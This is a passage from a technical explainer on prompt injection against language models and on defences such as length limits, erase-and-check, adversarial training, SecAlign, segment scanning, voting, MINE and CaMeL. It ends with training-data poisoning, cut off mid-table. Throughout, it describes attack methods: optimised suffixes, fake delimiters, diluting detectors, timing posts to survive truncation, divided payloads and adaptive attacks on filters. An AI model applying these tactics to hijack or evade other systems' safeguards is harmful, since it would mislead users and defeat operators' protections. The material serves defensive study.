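The first premise is false for short instructions. A 13-word instruction displaced the user's task on GPT-4 in 2023, and people who plant injections on real web pages also keep them short. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, reviewed all 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of them. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, nine have about 20 words or fewer and one has just under 40. A limit of 30 tokens, or about 22 words, would still allow those nine.

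These counts are a lower bound, because the search could find only explicit text in wordings the researchers had anticipated. Most of the short injections tested failed, so their popularity doesn't show that they work well. Many of the people who wrote injections weren't trying to harm users. Site operators placed 78% of the injections, often to disrupt or keep out programs that collect text for AI companies, and only 13 injections tried to extract secrets.

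Optimised strings need some length, but not much. In the 2023 experiments, forcing a model to produce one arbitrary token took roughly ten optimised tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, attacked a small detector that caught every harmful request in their test set. Adding 12 optimised tokens to each request reduced its detection rate to zero. A length limit that excluded a 12-token string would also restrict honest reviewers to about eight words.

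Padding that dilutes a detector's signal takes thousands of tokens, but the adversary doesn't have to write them. In the shop, the 99 honest reviews around the hostile one can already have this effect. A limit on each review leaves most of that text in place, which is a reason to limit the whole input, even if the attack itself can be short.

OpenAI's advice concerns text that the user enters. A 200-token limit on a shopper's question doesn't shorten the reviews, and a ten-word request can send an agent to a page of 50,000 tokens. To restrict how much text a third party can supply, the operator has to limit the reviews, web pages and tool results that the model reads.

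### Four ways to shorten the input

An operator can cap the whole input, cap each source, cut off text beyond a certain length (truncation), or have a model summarise each source before another model reads the results. The table applies each method to the shop's 100 reviews, each 100 tokens long and one of them hostile. As before, the shares exclude the operator's short instruction.

| Method | Length of injected text | Adversary's share | Position | Attempts |
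|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 tokens | 1% | Any of 100 places | One per summary |
| 5,000 tokens in all, filled with 50 random reviews | 100 tokens | 2% if chosen | Any of 50 places | Half as many on average |
| 30 tokens per review | 30 tokens | 1% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Truncation after 5,000 tokens | 100 tokens | 2% if in the first half | Only the first 50 places count | Depends on the sorting |
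| Each review summarised in 20 tokens | 100 tokens for the first model, up to 20 for the second | 100% for the first model, 1% for the second | Alone, then any of 100 places | Unchanged |

None of these methods changes the number of poisoned documents in training data. If a developer later trained on the reviews, a cap on their length when they were posted would make each poisoned document shorter, but there could be just as many.

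With a cap on the whole input, the shop selects the hostile review less often. When the shop does select it, the review's share of the input doubles, because the cap removes honest text around it.

Capping the length of each source shortens the injected text but can leave the adversary's share of the input unchanged. If 100 reviewers all write up to the limit, cutting it from 100 tokens to 30 reduces the hostile review from 100 tokens out of 10,000 to 30 out of 3,000, which is 1% in both cases. The share falls only if the cap shortens the adversary's text proportionally more than everyone else's. Suppose the 99 honest reviews average 40 tokens and the adversary writes 400. The adversary's share is then 400 / 4,360, or 9.2%, and a cap of 100 tokens would reduce it to about 2.5%, assuming it cuts none of the honest reviews. An adversary with ten accounts could get around this by posting ten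 reviews of 100 tokens, so the shop also has to limit how many reviews one person can post.

When a system truncates its input, the position of an injection can determine whether the model sees it. If the shop lists the newest reviews first and cuts off the rest, an adversary can post just before the next summary, so that the new review is included and older honest ones are cut. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found about 53% of its injections in the HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page, or early in the HTML. A program that reads the raw response and keeps only the beginning would keep many of these injections and discard honest text further down. Truncation can also remove a safeguard, such as an instruction that the operator repeats after the document.

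Summarising each review first gives the second model less text to read, but it exposes the first model to the full injection, with no honest reviews to offset it. A short instruction could make the first model write a new instruction into its summary, which the second model would then read. An optimised string is less likely to survive because it depends on exact tokens, which the summary would replace. The operator can reduce the risk further by having the first model return only a choice from a fixed list, such as a rating from one to five. The hostile review could then change only its own rating, which an ordinary fake review can do anyway. OpenAI similarly suggests replacing free-text user input with menus of fixed options where possible.

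### The cost to long documents

Shortening inputs also removes information that honest users need. If two of the 100 reviewers report that a charger overheats, a random selection of 50 reviews will miss both reports about 25% of the time. A limit of 30 tokens per review would keep both reviews but leave each writer only about 22 words to describe the fault.

When a task involves long documents, the operator often can't set the limit low enough to reduce the risk much. A tool that reviews 10,000-token scientific papers has to accept the full length, and a paper's author controls all of that text, so an adversarial author has room for dozens of many-shot examples. A lawyer who gives a model a 60,000-token contract needs it to read the whole contract, because a definition on page 3 may determine what a clause on page 80 means. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model would see only 13% of the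 contract.

An operator can reduce this drawback by setting a different limit for each task. A spam filter might need only the first few hundred tokens of a message. The contract tool needs the entire file, so its limit provides little protection, even though an injection there could do more damage than one in the spam filter.

### When a page does not fit

A model's context window also limits input length, and a model can look safer than it is when a page exceeds that limit. This happened in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, where 13 models summarised pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats. The researchers read all 5,200 outputs. The table gives the results in percent, and its last column leaves out runs that produced no usable output.

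| Format | Followed the injection | No usable output | Followed it, among usable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| HTML | 1.1 | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| Raw server response | 0.2 | 25.8 | 0.3 |

The raw response looks almost twenty times safer than plain text, partly because runs with no usable output count as failed attacks even though the model didn't resist the attack. A quarter of the raw-response runs ended this way, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for some models' context windows.

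The correction in the last column is small, but it assumes that the failed runs would have followed injections at the same rate as the others. That may be too optimistic, because small models were the most sensitive to long inputs and also the most likely to follow injections, at 8.0% on plain text. If all the failed runs on raw responses had followed the injection at that rate, the total would have been about 2.3% instead of 0.2%. That is still below the 3.9% for plain text, so overflow probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers attribute the rest to signs in HTML and raw responses, absent from plain text, that a piece of text is hidden from human readers.

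Removing the markup is a common way to shorten a page. It makes the page much shorter and almost eliminates the failures, but it also removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

Failures could also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A can't process 60% of the test pages and follows the injection on 10% of the others, for an ASR of 4%. Model B can read every page and follows the injection on 6%. A looks safer, but an adversary who controls a page can make it short enough for A to read, and A then follows the injection 10% of the time. A test should therefore count runs without usable output separately from runs in which the model did the user's task, and include pages short enough for every model.

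### A guarantee up to a fixed length

A limit on input length is more useful when a defence can guarantee something about every text within that limit. Kumar and colleagues obtained such a guarantee for harmful requests with a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels a text as harmful or safe.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request *P*, and an attacker adds up to *d* tokens after *P* to fool it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text and on versions with the last token deleted, the last two deleted, and so on up to *d*. It rejects the input if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added six tokens, whatever they are, deleting the last six leaves exactly *P*, which the filter recognises.

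For a filter that sometimes makes mistakes, Kumar and colleagues prove that

E[erase-and-check(*P* + α)] ≥ E[filter(*P*)] for every α of at most *d* tokens

Here α is the added text, both functions return 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over a set of harmful requests. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a fraction of attacked requests as the filter catches of unaltered ones. A developer can calculate this guarantee by running the filter on unaltered requests, without simulating any attack.

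If the added tokens can be anywhere, the procedure has to delete more combinations. The table shows the number of checks for an input of *n* tokens. The third column is for a 16-token request (the average length in Kumar and colleagues' tests) with 20 added tokens.

| Where the added tokens can be | Number of checks | 36-token message, *d* = 20 | Shop's 10,000-token input, *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
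| At the end (a suffix) | *d* + 1 | 21 | 101 |
| In one block anywhere (an insertion) | About *nd* | 531 | About 1 million |
| Scattered anywhere | Grows as *n*ᵈ | About 55 billion | About 10²⁴² |

With *k* separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (*nd*)ᵏ. On an A100 chip, the small trained filter took 0.30 seconds per prompt to check for one block of up to 30 tokens. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds with *d* = 2, 4.59 seconds with *d* = 4 and 28.11 seconds with *d* = 6. All of these prompts had at most 33 tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, but an attacker could write one if defenders checked only for blocks.

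The certificate holds only for harmful requests that the filter recognises. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certificate doesn't cover the other 8%. A small classifier called DistilBERT recognised all 120 of its test requests after training on 400 others from the same collection, but it might do worse on requests of a different kind. The certificate also covers only added tokens, so an attacker can get through by rewording the request until the filter misses it.

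False alarms matter too, because erase-and-check rejects a safe prompt if it flags any version of it. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check with Llama 2 passed 97% of safe prompts. Its accuracy fell faster when it checked for insertions, which Kumar and colleagues tested only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT passed more than 98% even when checking for insertions of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts.

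Kumar and colleagues also tried variants that need less computation but give up the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it caught more than 90% of requests with optimised suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score. It caught over 94% after nine deletions.

Prompt injection is a harder case. The filter has to recognise the unaltered attack, so the shop would need a filter trained to detect injected instructions instead of harmful requests. In the shop's input, *P* would contain all the honest reviews as well as a plain injected instruction. The certificate would then be only as good as the filter's performance on that long text, and diluting the instruction among the reviews may weaken that performance.

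A third party could also exploit the rejections. A hostile reviewer could include an openly harmful sentence so that the filter rejects the whole input and the shop can't publish a summary. Kumar and colleagues assume that nobody would want to make a safe prompt look harmful, which is reasonable when the attacker is the user but doesn't cover this case.

A length limit can supply the value of *d*. If a chat service accepts at most 30 tokens per message, setting *d* to 30 covers every suffix a user could add. Without a limit, the attacker could add 31 tokens and the guarantee would no longer apply.

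### Training on short suffixes

Developers can also make the model itself more resistant through adversarial training, in which they generate attacks on the model and train it to refuse them. Generating long optimised suffixes takes a lot of compute. Adversarial training of one model, Vicuna-7B, took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that the training suffixes can be much shorter than the attacks. They find that training on suffixes with a length of order √*M* is enough to defend against suffixes with a length of order *M*.

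Their result depends on the ratio

√*M*ₜₑₛₜ / *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ

where *M*ₜₑₛₜ is the length of the attacker's suffix and *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is the length used in training. If a developer trains on 20-token suffixes and an attacker uses 100 tokens, the ratio is 10 / 20, or 0.5. If the attacker uses 400 tokens, the developer can keep the ratio at 0.5 by training on 40. An attack four times as long therefore requires training suffixes only twice as long. The phrase "of order" leaves out constant factors, so the theory doesn't say which ratio is low enough to be safe.

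The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. It uses a linear transformer with a single layer, which learns from examples in its input to predict a number (linear regression). The attacker adds *M*ₜₑₛₜ further examples, each altered by a limited amount, to make the prediction as wrong as possible. With *N* original examples, each consisting of *D* numbers, the average error is at most

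O(*D*) + O(*D*²/*N*) + O(*N*² *M*ₜₑₛₜ² / *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ⁴)

O( ) means "at most a constant times". The last term contains the fourth power of the ratio, so doubling the ratio multiplies that term by 16. The formula holds only if the added examples don't greatly outnumber the original ones. It is an upper bound, so a high value doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

Fu and colleagues then tested five open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the same search method, GCG, generated both the training and attack suffixes, the correlation between the ratio and the attack success rate was above 0.7 on every model. This confirms that longer attack suffixes succeed more often and that training on longer suffixes reduces their success. It doesn't establish the square root in the ratio,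 since other formulas that increase with *M*ₜₑₛₜ and decrease with *M*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ might fit as well.

The relationship was less reliable for four attacks that the models hadn't trained against. For one, GCQ, the correlation was about 0.7 on four models but zero on Llama-3-8B. Two others almost always failed after the training, so there was little variation to explain. Still, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting.

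Fu and colleagues also tested two jailbreaks that don't use suffixes. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 84% of the time on the original Vicuna-7B. Its success rate was 42% after the model was trained on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones, so longer training suffixes didn't help further. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes, fell from 76% to zero after training on 20-token suffixes.

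None of these tests involved an injection in a third party's document. The result may not extend to many-shot attacks either, since in experiments by Anil and colleagues, training on short ones only delayed longer ones. The longest suffix Fu and colleagues tested was 120 tokens, about the length of a single many-shot example.

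## Splitting the input into segments as a defence

An operator who can't shorten the input can still divide it. A segment is a part of the input that the application treats as a unit, such as one review, one retrieved passage or a block of 500 tokens. Developers use the word "segmentation" for three different operations:

- Marking labels parts of the input as instructions or data, but one model still reads everything together.
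- Scanning passes each segment to a detector before the model reads the input.
- Separate processing has the model answer from each segment alone, and the application then combines the answers.

In the online shop, marking would label all 100 reviews as data, scanning would check each review for instructions, and separate processing would produce 100 small answers. Only separate processing stops the hostile review from affecting how the model reads the other 99.

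### Marking the data

The simplest form of marking puts delimiters, such as tags or quotation marks, around the untrusted text and tells the model that everything between them is data. An adversary can write a fake closing delimiter, and even intact delimiters don't prevent the model from following instructions between them. In *LongPIBench*, delimiters lowered the average ASR over the four jobs only from 98% to 96%.

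*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) strengthened marking with a filter and special training. A program receives the instruction and the data separately and joins them with reserved tokens. Its filter deletes any copies of these tokens from the data and repeats this until none remain, because deleting one from the middle of a string can join two halves of another. The filter therefore keeps reserved tokens out of a third party's text, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will treat the text between them.

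The model has to learn from examples to ignore instructions in the data. Chen and colleagues took base models, which had only learned to continue text, and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions and answers. Half of the examples were unchanged. In about a quarter, the data ended with a second instruction, taken from another example. In the rest, a fake answer came before the second instruction, as if a new turn in the conversation had begun. The correct answer always responded only to the real instruction.

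StruQ was tested on 208 short inputs, with a payload that told the model to print a fixed word. An attack that copied the real segment markers succeeded 96% of the time on ordinary versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, but never on the versions with StruQ. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time with StruQ, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed. But GCG, which optimises a string of tokens using the model's weights, succeeded against StruQ 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

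Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to StruQ's training objective. StruQ only makes the right answer more likely. A model has so many possible outputs that raising the probability of one has little effect on the probability of the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, rewarding one and penalising the other, by minimising

−log σ( β log [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] )

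Here *x* is an input with an injection, *y*₁ is the answer to the real instruction and *y*₂ is the answer to the injected one. π is the model during training and π₀ is the same model before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training leaves the probability of *y*₁ unchanged and lowers the log probability of *y*₂ by 20, the loss falls to 0.13. Both answers come from the original examples, so nobody has to label them by hand.

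The table gives the highest ASR, in percent, that any of three optimised attacks reached on two chat models.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 |

### Why a learned boundary is not an enforced one

SecAlign's training examples always had the injection at the end of the data, so a model could fit them equally well by learning to ignore instructions in the data or to ignore the last instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that a larger model had learned to ignore the last instruction. When an agent starts work, that instruction is often the user's request, which comes after the system prompt. The model ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

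The improved method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the training injections at the start of the data. It also uses answers the model wrote before training, so the model doesn't have to learn another model's style at the same time. The table gives results in percent for three versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The agent tasks come from AgentDojo, a common test for agents that use tools.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
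|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks completed without an attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| ASR on agent tasks | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| ASR of GCG on short text tasks | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's attack success rate of zero on agent tasks is misleading because the agent rarely does anything, including what an attacker wants. The high completion rate with Meta-SecAlign is unusual because the undefended model often made no usable tool call or kept repeating the same calls, and the training happened to fix this. Other models completed about as many tasks as before, or slightly fewer.

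The last row shows how much weaker the learned boundary is than an enforced one. A parameterised database query always treats hostile data as data, whereas Meta-SecAlign makes the model likely to do so when the input resembles its training examples. An optimiser can search for inputs that don't resemble them. The developer can even adjust the defence gradually by scaling the weights that the training added, and the average ASR rises as those weights shrink.

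A learned boundary can also work for one kind of task and fail for another. In the same study, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in AgentDojo but 52.6% of the time in SEP, a test of instruction following. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. Text length also matters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign stopped every attack on an abstract in *LongPIBench* but failed on full papers. An adversary who has poisoned the training data could teach the model to ignore the boundary whenever a trigger appears.

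Marking also depends on the application separating trusted text from untrusted text. If a user pastes a stranger's email into their request, the application will probably label the whole message as the user's instruction.

### Scanning each segment

Defenders can reduce dilution by splitting the input into segments and scanning each one separately. A 50-token injected instruction makes up 0.5% of a 10,000-token input, 5% of a 1,000-token segment and half of a 100-token segment. A detector that misses the instruction in the whole input might catch it in a small segment.

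However, the detector now has to judge 100 texts instead of one. If the application rejects the input whenever the detector flags any segment, it will reject more clean inputs as the number of segments grows. If the errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, the application would reject 9.6% of clean inputs with 10 segments and about 63% with 100. To reject only 1% of clean inputs with 100 segments, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in ten thousand per segment. The problem is less severe if the false alarms cluster in a few unusual documents.

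*LongPIBench* tested this trade-off by splitting documents into segments of various sizes and flagging the whole document if the detector flagged any segment. As the segments got larger, most detectors missed more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. No detector achieved a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms at any segment size.

The detectors were already unreliable on undivided documents. The table gives their error rates in percent, averaged over the four jobs.

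| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 36 | 11 |
| DataSentinel | 83 | 4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 71 | 1 |
| Prompt Guard | 1 | 60 |
| PIShield | 0 | 44 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0 | 100 |

Splitting could help the last three most, which rarely or never flag a clean document. It would do little for DataSentinel or Prompt Guard 2, which miss few attacks and already flag most clean documents.

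The application could also delete only the flagged segments. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean input of 100 segments would lose one segment on average. The shop could easily do without one honest review, but a lawyer might not notice that a definition was missing from a contract. Deleting flagged segments also doesn't stop attacks that the detector misses.

### Payloads divided between segments

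A boundary between segments can cut an injected instruction in half, and the detector may find neither half suspicious. Overlapping segments prevent this for short instructions. If each segment repeats the last *o* tokens of the one before it, any instruction of up to *o* tokens appears whole in at least one segment. Dividing a 10,000-token document into segments of 200 tokens gives 50 segments without overlap and 99 with an overlap of 100 tokens. The detector must then process almost twice as many tokens and has almost twice as many chances to raise a false alarm.

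Overlap between segments doesn't help if the adversary puts the parts of an attack far apart. One passage in a long report could introduce an abbreviation, another could define a rule for handling it, and a third could mention it in an ordinary sentence. No passage would look like an attack on its own, but the model reads them together and could combine them into an instruction.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often such divided payloads succeed against a scanner. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test Meta-SecAlign on injections that reinforce one another across several untrusted messages. They did test it on news articles that each contained 2 to 10 injections, and Meta-SecAlign reduced the ASR from 52.9% to zero. But those injections shared a goal and were all in one article, so the test provides little evidence about instructions that only make sense when the model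 combines parts from different places.

How much an adversary can divide a payload depends on how many segments they can write in. A shop reviewer can write in only one unless they open more accounts, while someone who writes a report or contract can write in every segment of it.

### Selecting relevant text instead of detecting attacks

The poor results for filters on long inputs in *LongPIBench* may not apply to every filter. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) reports much better results with a filter that keeps the parts of a document that best match the user's question and discards the rest. If the question is about who designed a building, an injected request to write a shoe advertisement is irrelevant, so the filter discards it without having to recognise it as an attack.

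MINE first divides the text into spans of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long. An encoder converts the question and each span into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. MINE then looks for the set of spans with the highest score:

score = −½ log(1 − *r*²) − α*v*

Here *r* is the similarity between the question's vector and the average direction of the chosen spans. The first term estimates mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. It is 0.05 for a similarity of 0.3 and 0.51 for a similarity of 0.8. *v* measures how widely the chosen spans are scattered around their average, and the weight α, set to 0.4, controls the size of the penalty for that scatter.

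A text with *n* spans has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to check. MINE instead gives every span a weight, adjusts all the weights over 20 steps to raise the score, and keeps the spans with the highest weights, 5 from short texts and 40 from long ones.

The penalty for scatter reduces the number of successful attacks. With Llama 3.1 70B on short texts, 7.6% of attacks succeeded when the defence kept the five spans most similar to the question, compared with 0.6% for MINE.

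To test long inputs, Phan and colleagues took 694 questions with short texts and had a language model expand each text to about 4,000 words on the same topic, without revealing the answer. The table shows the results on the long texts as percentages, averaged over five kinds of fixed attack.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, MINE | Correct answers, no defence | Correct answers, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
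| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.4 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.5 | 0.4 | 29.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.5 | 0.7 | 30.7 | 85.6 |

The average ASR was within about one percentage point of the rate on short texts for all three models. A trained detector that removes injected text was more secure, with an ASR of zero. But when the injection looked like a natural continuation of the conversation, the models answered only 20% to 26% of the long-text questions correctly with that detector, compared with 82% to 87% with MINE.

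Phan and colleagues then designed an attack with full knowledge of MINE and its settings. The attack puts two injections that match the document's topic at opposite ends of the text, so that either one can get past the filter. With Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded against MINE 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% on long ones. The model answered 85.5% of the questions correctly on short texts and 65.1% on long ones.

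So MINE's protection wasn't stable across text lengths when the attacker knew how it worked. It still did better than no defence, where the same attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on long texts. Part of the increase with length may come from MINE's settings, since it keeps 40 spans from a long text and only 5 from a short one, which leaves more places for an injected span. The attack makes two separate attempts in each document, so it doesn't test a payload divided between spans.

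MINE also needs a question that makes most of the text irrelevant. In the shop, the task is to summarise all the reviews, and a hostile review about the right product is as relevant as an honest one. A lawyer who asks for every unusual clause in a contract has the same problem, because the filter can't tell in advance which clauses are unusual. MINE worked well on InjecAgent, which tests malicious instructions in a tool's output. It reduced the ASR from 98.8% to 0.1% on Qwen3 30B and from 96.5% to 2.1% on Llama 3.1 70B, but the attacks were again fixed.

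### Answering from each segment alone

Processing segments separately can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An application divides its sources into segments, asks the model the same question about each one alone, and takes the most common answer. An attacker who controls one segment can completely control the answer for that segment, but can't change the other answers, because the model never reads the segments together.

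Let *c* be the number of contaminated segments. Among the honest segments, let *a* be the number of votes for the right answer and *b* the number for the most popular wrong one. The adversary does best by giving all *c* contaminated votes to that wrong answer, so the right answer wins if

*a* > *b* + *c*

With 10 segments, 2 of them contaminated, there are 8 honest votes. If all eight are right, the right answer wins by 8 to 2. When every honest segment votes, six right answers are always enough, because the right answer still wins by 6 to 4 even if the other two honest segments make the same mistake as the contaminated ones. If only five are right and the other three make that mistake, the vote is tied at 5 to 5 and the guarantee fails.

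The model should abstain when a segment doesn't contain the answer. If only three honest segments contain it and the other five abstain, the right answer wins by 3 to 2, but if only two contain it, the vote is tied.

The operator sees only the final vote and doesn't know which segments are contaminated. Each contaminated segment could have moved one vote from one answer to the other, which changes the gap between them by two. If at most *c* segments are contaminated, an answer that leads by more than 2*c* would have won without the attack. When *c* is two, the operator can rely on a result of 8 to 2, where the lead is six, but not on 7 to 3, which might have been 5 to 5 without the attack.

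The guarantee holds for injected text of any wording or length, including optimised text. In *ObliInjection*, one optimised review among 100 controlled nearly every summary when the model read all the reviews together. If the model processed each review separately, the same review would have one vote in 100.

But the guarantee requires a limit on the number of contaminated segments, so the way the application divides the text matters. If it cuts the input into fixed blocks of 100 tokens, one hostile passage of 1,000 tokens can contaminate 11 blocks. Making each source one segment gives that passage a single vote, although an adversary with ten accounts would still have ten votes.

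### Combining answers written in free text

Votes are easy to count when the model chooses from a list, but harder when it writes its own answer, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that deals with this problem. It protects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, has the model respond to each group separately, and combines the responses in one of two ways.

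The first method extracts keywords from each response, counts each keyword at most once per response, and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without access to the passages. If a keyword has to appear in at least three responses, two contaminated responses can't introduce a keyword by themselves, but they can help a mistaken keyword from an uncontaminated response reach the threshold.

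The second method combines the responses while the model is writing them. For each new token, the model calculates a separate set of probabilities from each group, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the groups before choosing one. A probability is between 0 and 1, so one contaminated group can't change any token's total by more than 1.

Grouping lets the model compare passages, but it weakens the guarantee. Splitting ten passages into groups of two gives five votes. Two hostile passages in different groups would control two votes, so the other three groups would all have to agree on the right answer. With two groups of five, the hostile passages could control both votes.

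Xiang and colleagues mainly tested RobustRAG with one hostile passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, it answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the hostile passage contained. The other 33% that it answered correctly aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof has to cover the worst possible attack. In tests with actual attacks, including prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

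Those tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are all old models, but the argument for the guarantee applies to any model. A better model could extend the guarantee to more questions by finding the right answer in more of the honest passages, but it can't help when hostile passages outnumber the useful honest ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't answer reliably from such passages alone.

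### What separate processing loses

Separate processing works badly when an answer depends on several segments together. The lawyer's contract sets a deadline of ten business days on page 80 but defines "business day" on page 3, so a model needs both pages to work out the deadline. If the contract is split into ten segments and the model answers honestly from each one alone, it will abstain on all of them.

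The application could instead ask about every pair of segments. Ten segments make 45 pairs, but only one pair contains both the definition and the clause. If two other segments are contaminated, 17 of the 45 pairs include at least one of them. The adversary could then have 17 votes against one for the right answer.

Voting also suppresses rare but true information. If two honest reviewers out of 100 report that a charger overheats, the other 98 will outvote them. The shop could include any fault that at least two reviewers mention, but then an adversary with two accounts could invent a fault. A higher threshold excludes more invented faults but also more real ones, so the operator has to decide which mistake is worse.

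Separate processing works much better for some tasks, such as counting the reviews that mention overheating. The application can ask a yes-or-no question about each review and add up the answers, so each hostile review can change the total by at most one. This takes 100 calls to the model instead of one, but each call is short and the application can run many at once.

### A planner and a quarantined reader

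An agent needs a different kind of protection, because an injection can make it send an email or delete a file. Developers can limit this harm by separating the model that plans actions from the model that reads untrusted text. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison proposed such a design, called the Dual LLM pattern. In it, a privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads untrusted documents but can't use any tools.

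In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The program calls the quarantined reader like an ordinary function to extract a piece of information, such as a date. The interpreter stores the result in a variable, and the reader can't send instructions back to the planner.

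Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a confidential report to the address in Bob's latest email. The planner writes a three-step program that fetches the email, has the reader extract the address, and sends the report there. If someone has tampered with the email, an injection in it can't add a step that deletes files, because the planner wrote the program without reading the email. But the injection could still make the reader return the adversary's address instead of Bob's.

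CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In the example, a policy could allow the assistant to send the report only to people who already have permission to read it. The interpreter would then block the email to the adversary, whatever the reader had returned.

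The interpreter enforces this boundary by applying the rules in code, so no wording in the email can change them. But the protection depends on the policies. If a policy allows the assistant to send the report to anyone, CaMeL will send it to the adversary.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of completed tasks comparatively modest and says CaMeL was much more secure than marking the data or repeating the user's instruction after it. It predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

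Some of the loss probably comes from the design itself. If a user asks an assistant to complete the to-do list in an email, the planner can't write the steps in advance without reading the list. Letting the list determine the steps would give control back to the untrusted text.

### Why summaries can still be wrong

CaMeL restricts the actions that untrusted text can cause, but it doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true. *CaMeLoT* points out that an injection can still alter the value that the reader returns, and if that value is a summary, altering it may be the adversary's only goal.

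In the shop, the planner's program would fetch the reviews, have the reader summarise them, and display the result. The hostile review could make the reader write a summary that recommends the rival's product, and the program would run as planned and display that summary. A policy that checks where the summary came from wouldn't help, because the shop wants to display text that comes from reviews.

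The altered text could also become an instruction again later. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines multi-agent systems in which an injection can spread from one agent to another. One agent might pass on a corrupted summary, which the next agent's planner then treats as a trusted request.

Letting the reader output only a rating from one to five for each review would limit the damage here too. If ordinary code then calculated the average, one hostile review among 100 could change it by at most 0.04 stars. However, shoppers would get no written summary.

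## How many poisoned training documents an attacker needs

Length limits, voting between segments and CaMeL all apply when a model reads its input. An adversary can also attack months earlier by writing text that a developer later uses for training.

The adversary's control over training data has two measures, the number of poisoned documents (the poison count) and their share of all training tokens (the poison rate). The same poison count gives a lower poison rate in a larger training set, and developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal, is to use about 20 training tokens for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers).

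The table compares 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total, with training sets of different sizes. The last column gives the number of such documents needed for a poison rate of 0.1%. The last row is a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Rate with 250 documents | Documents for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
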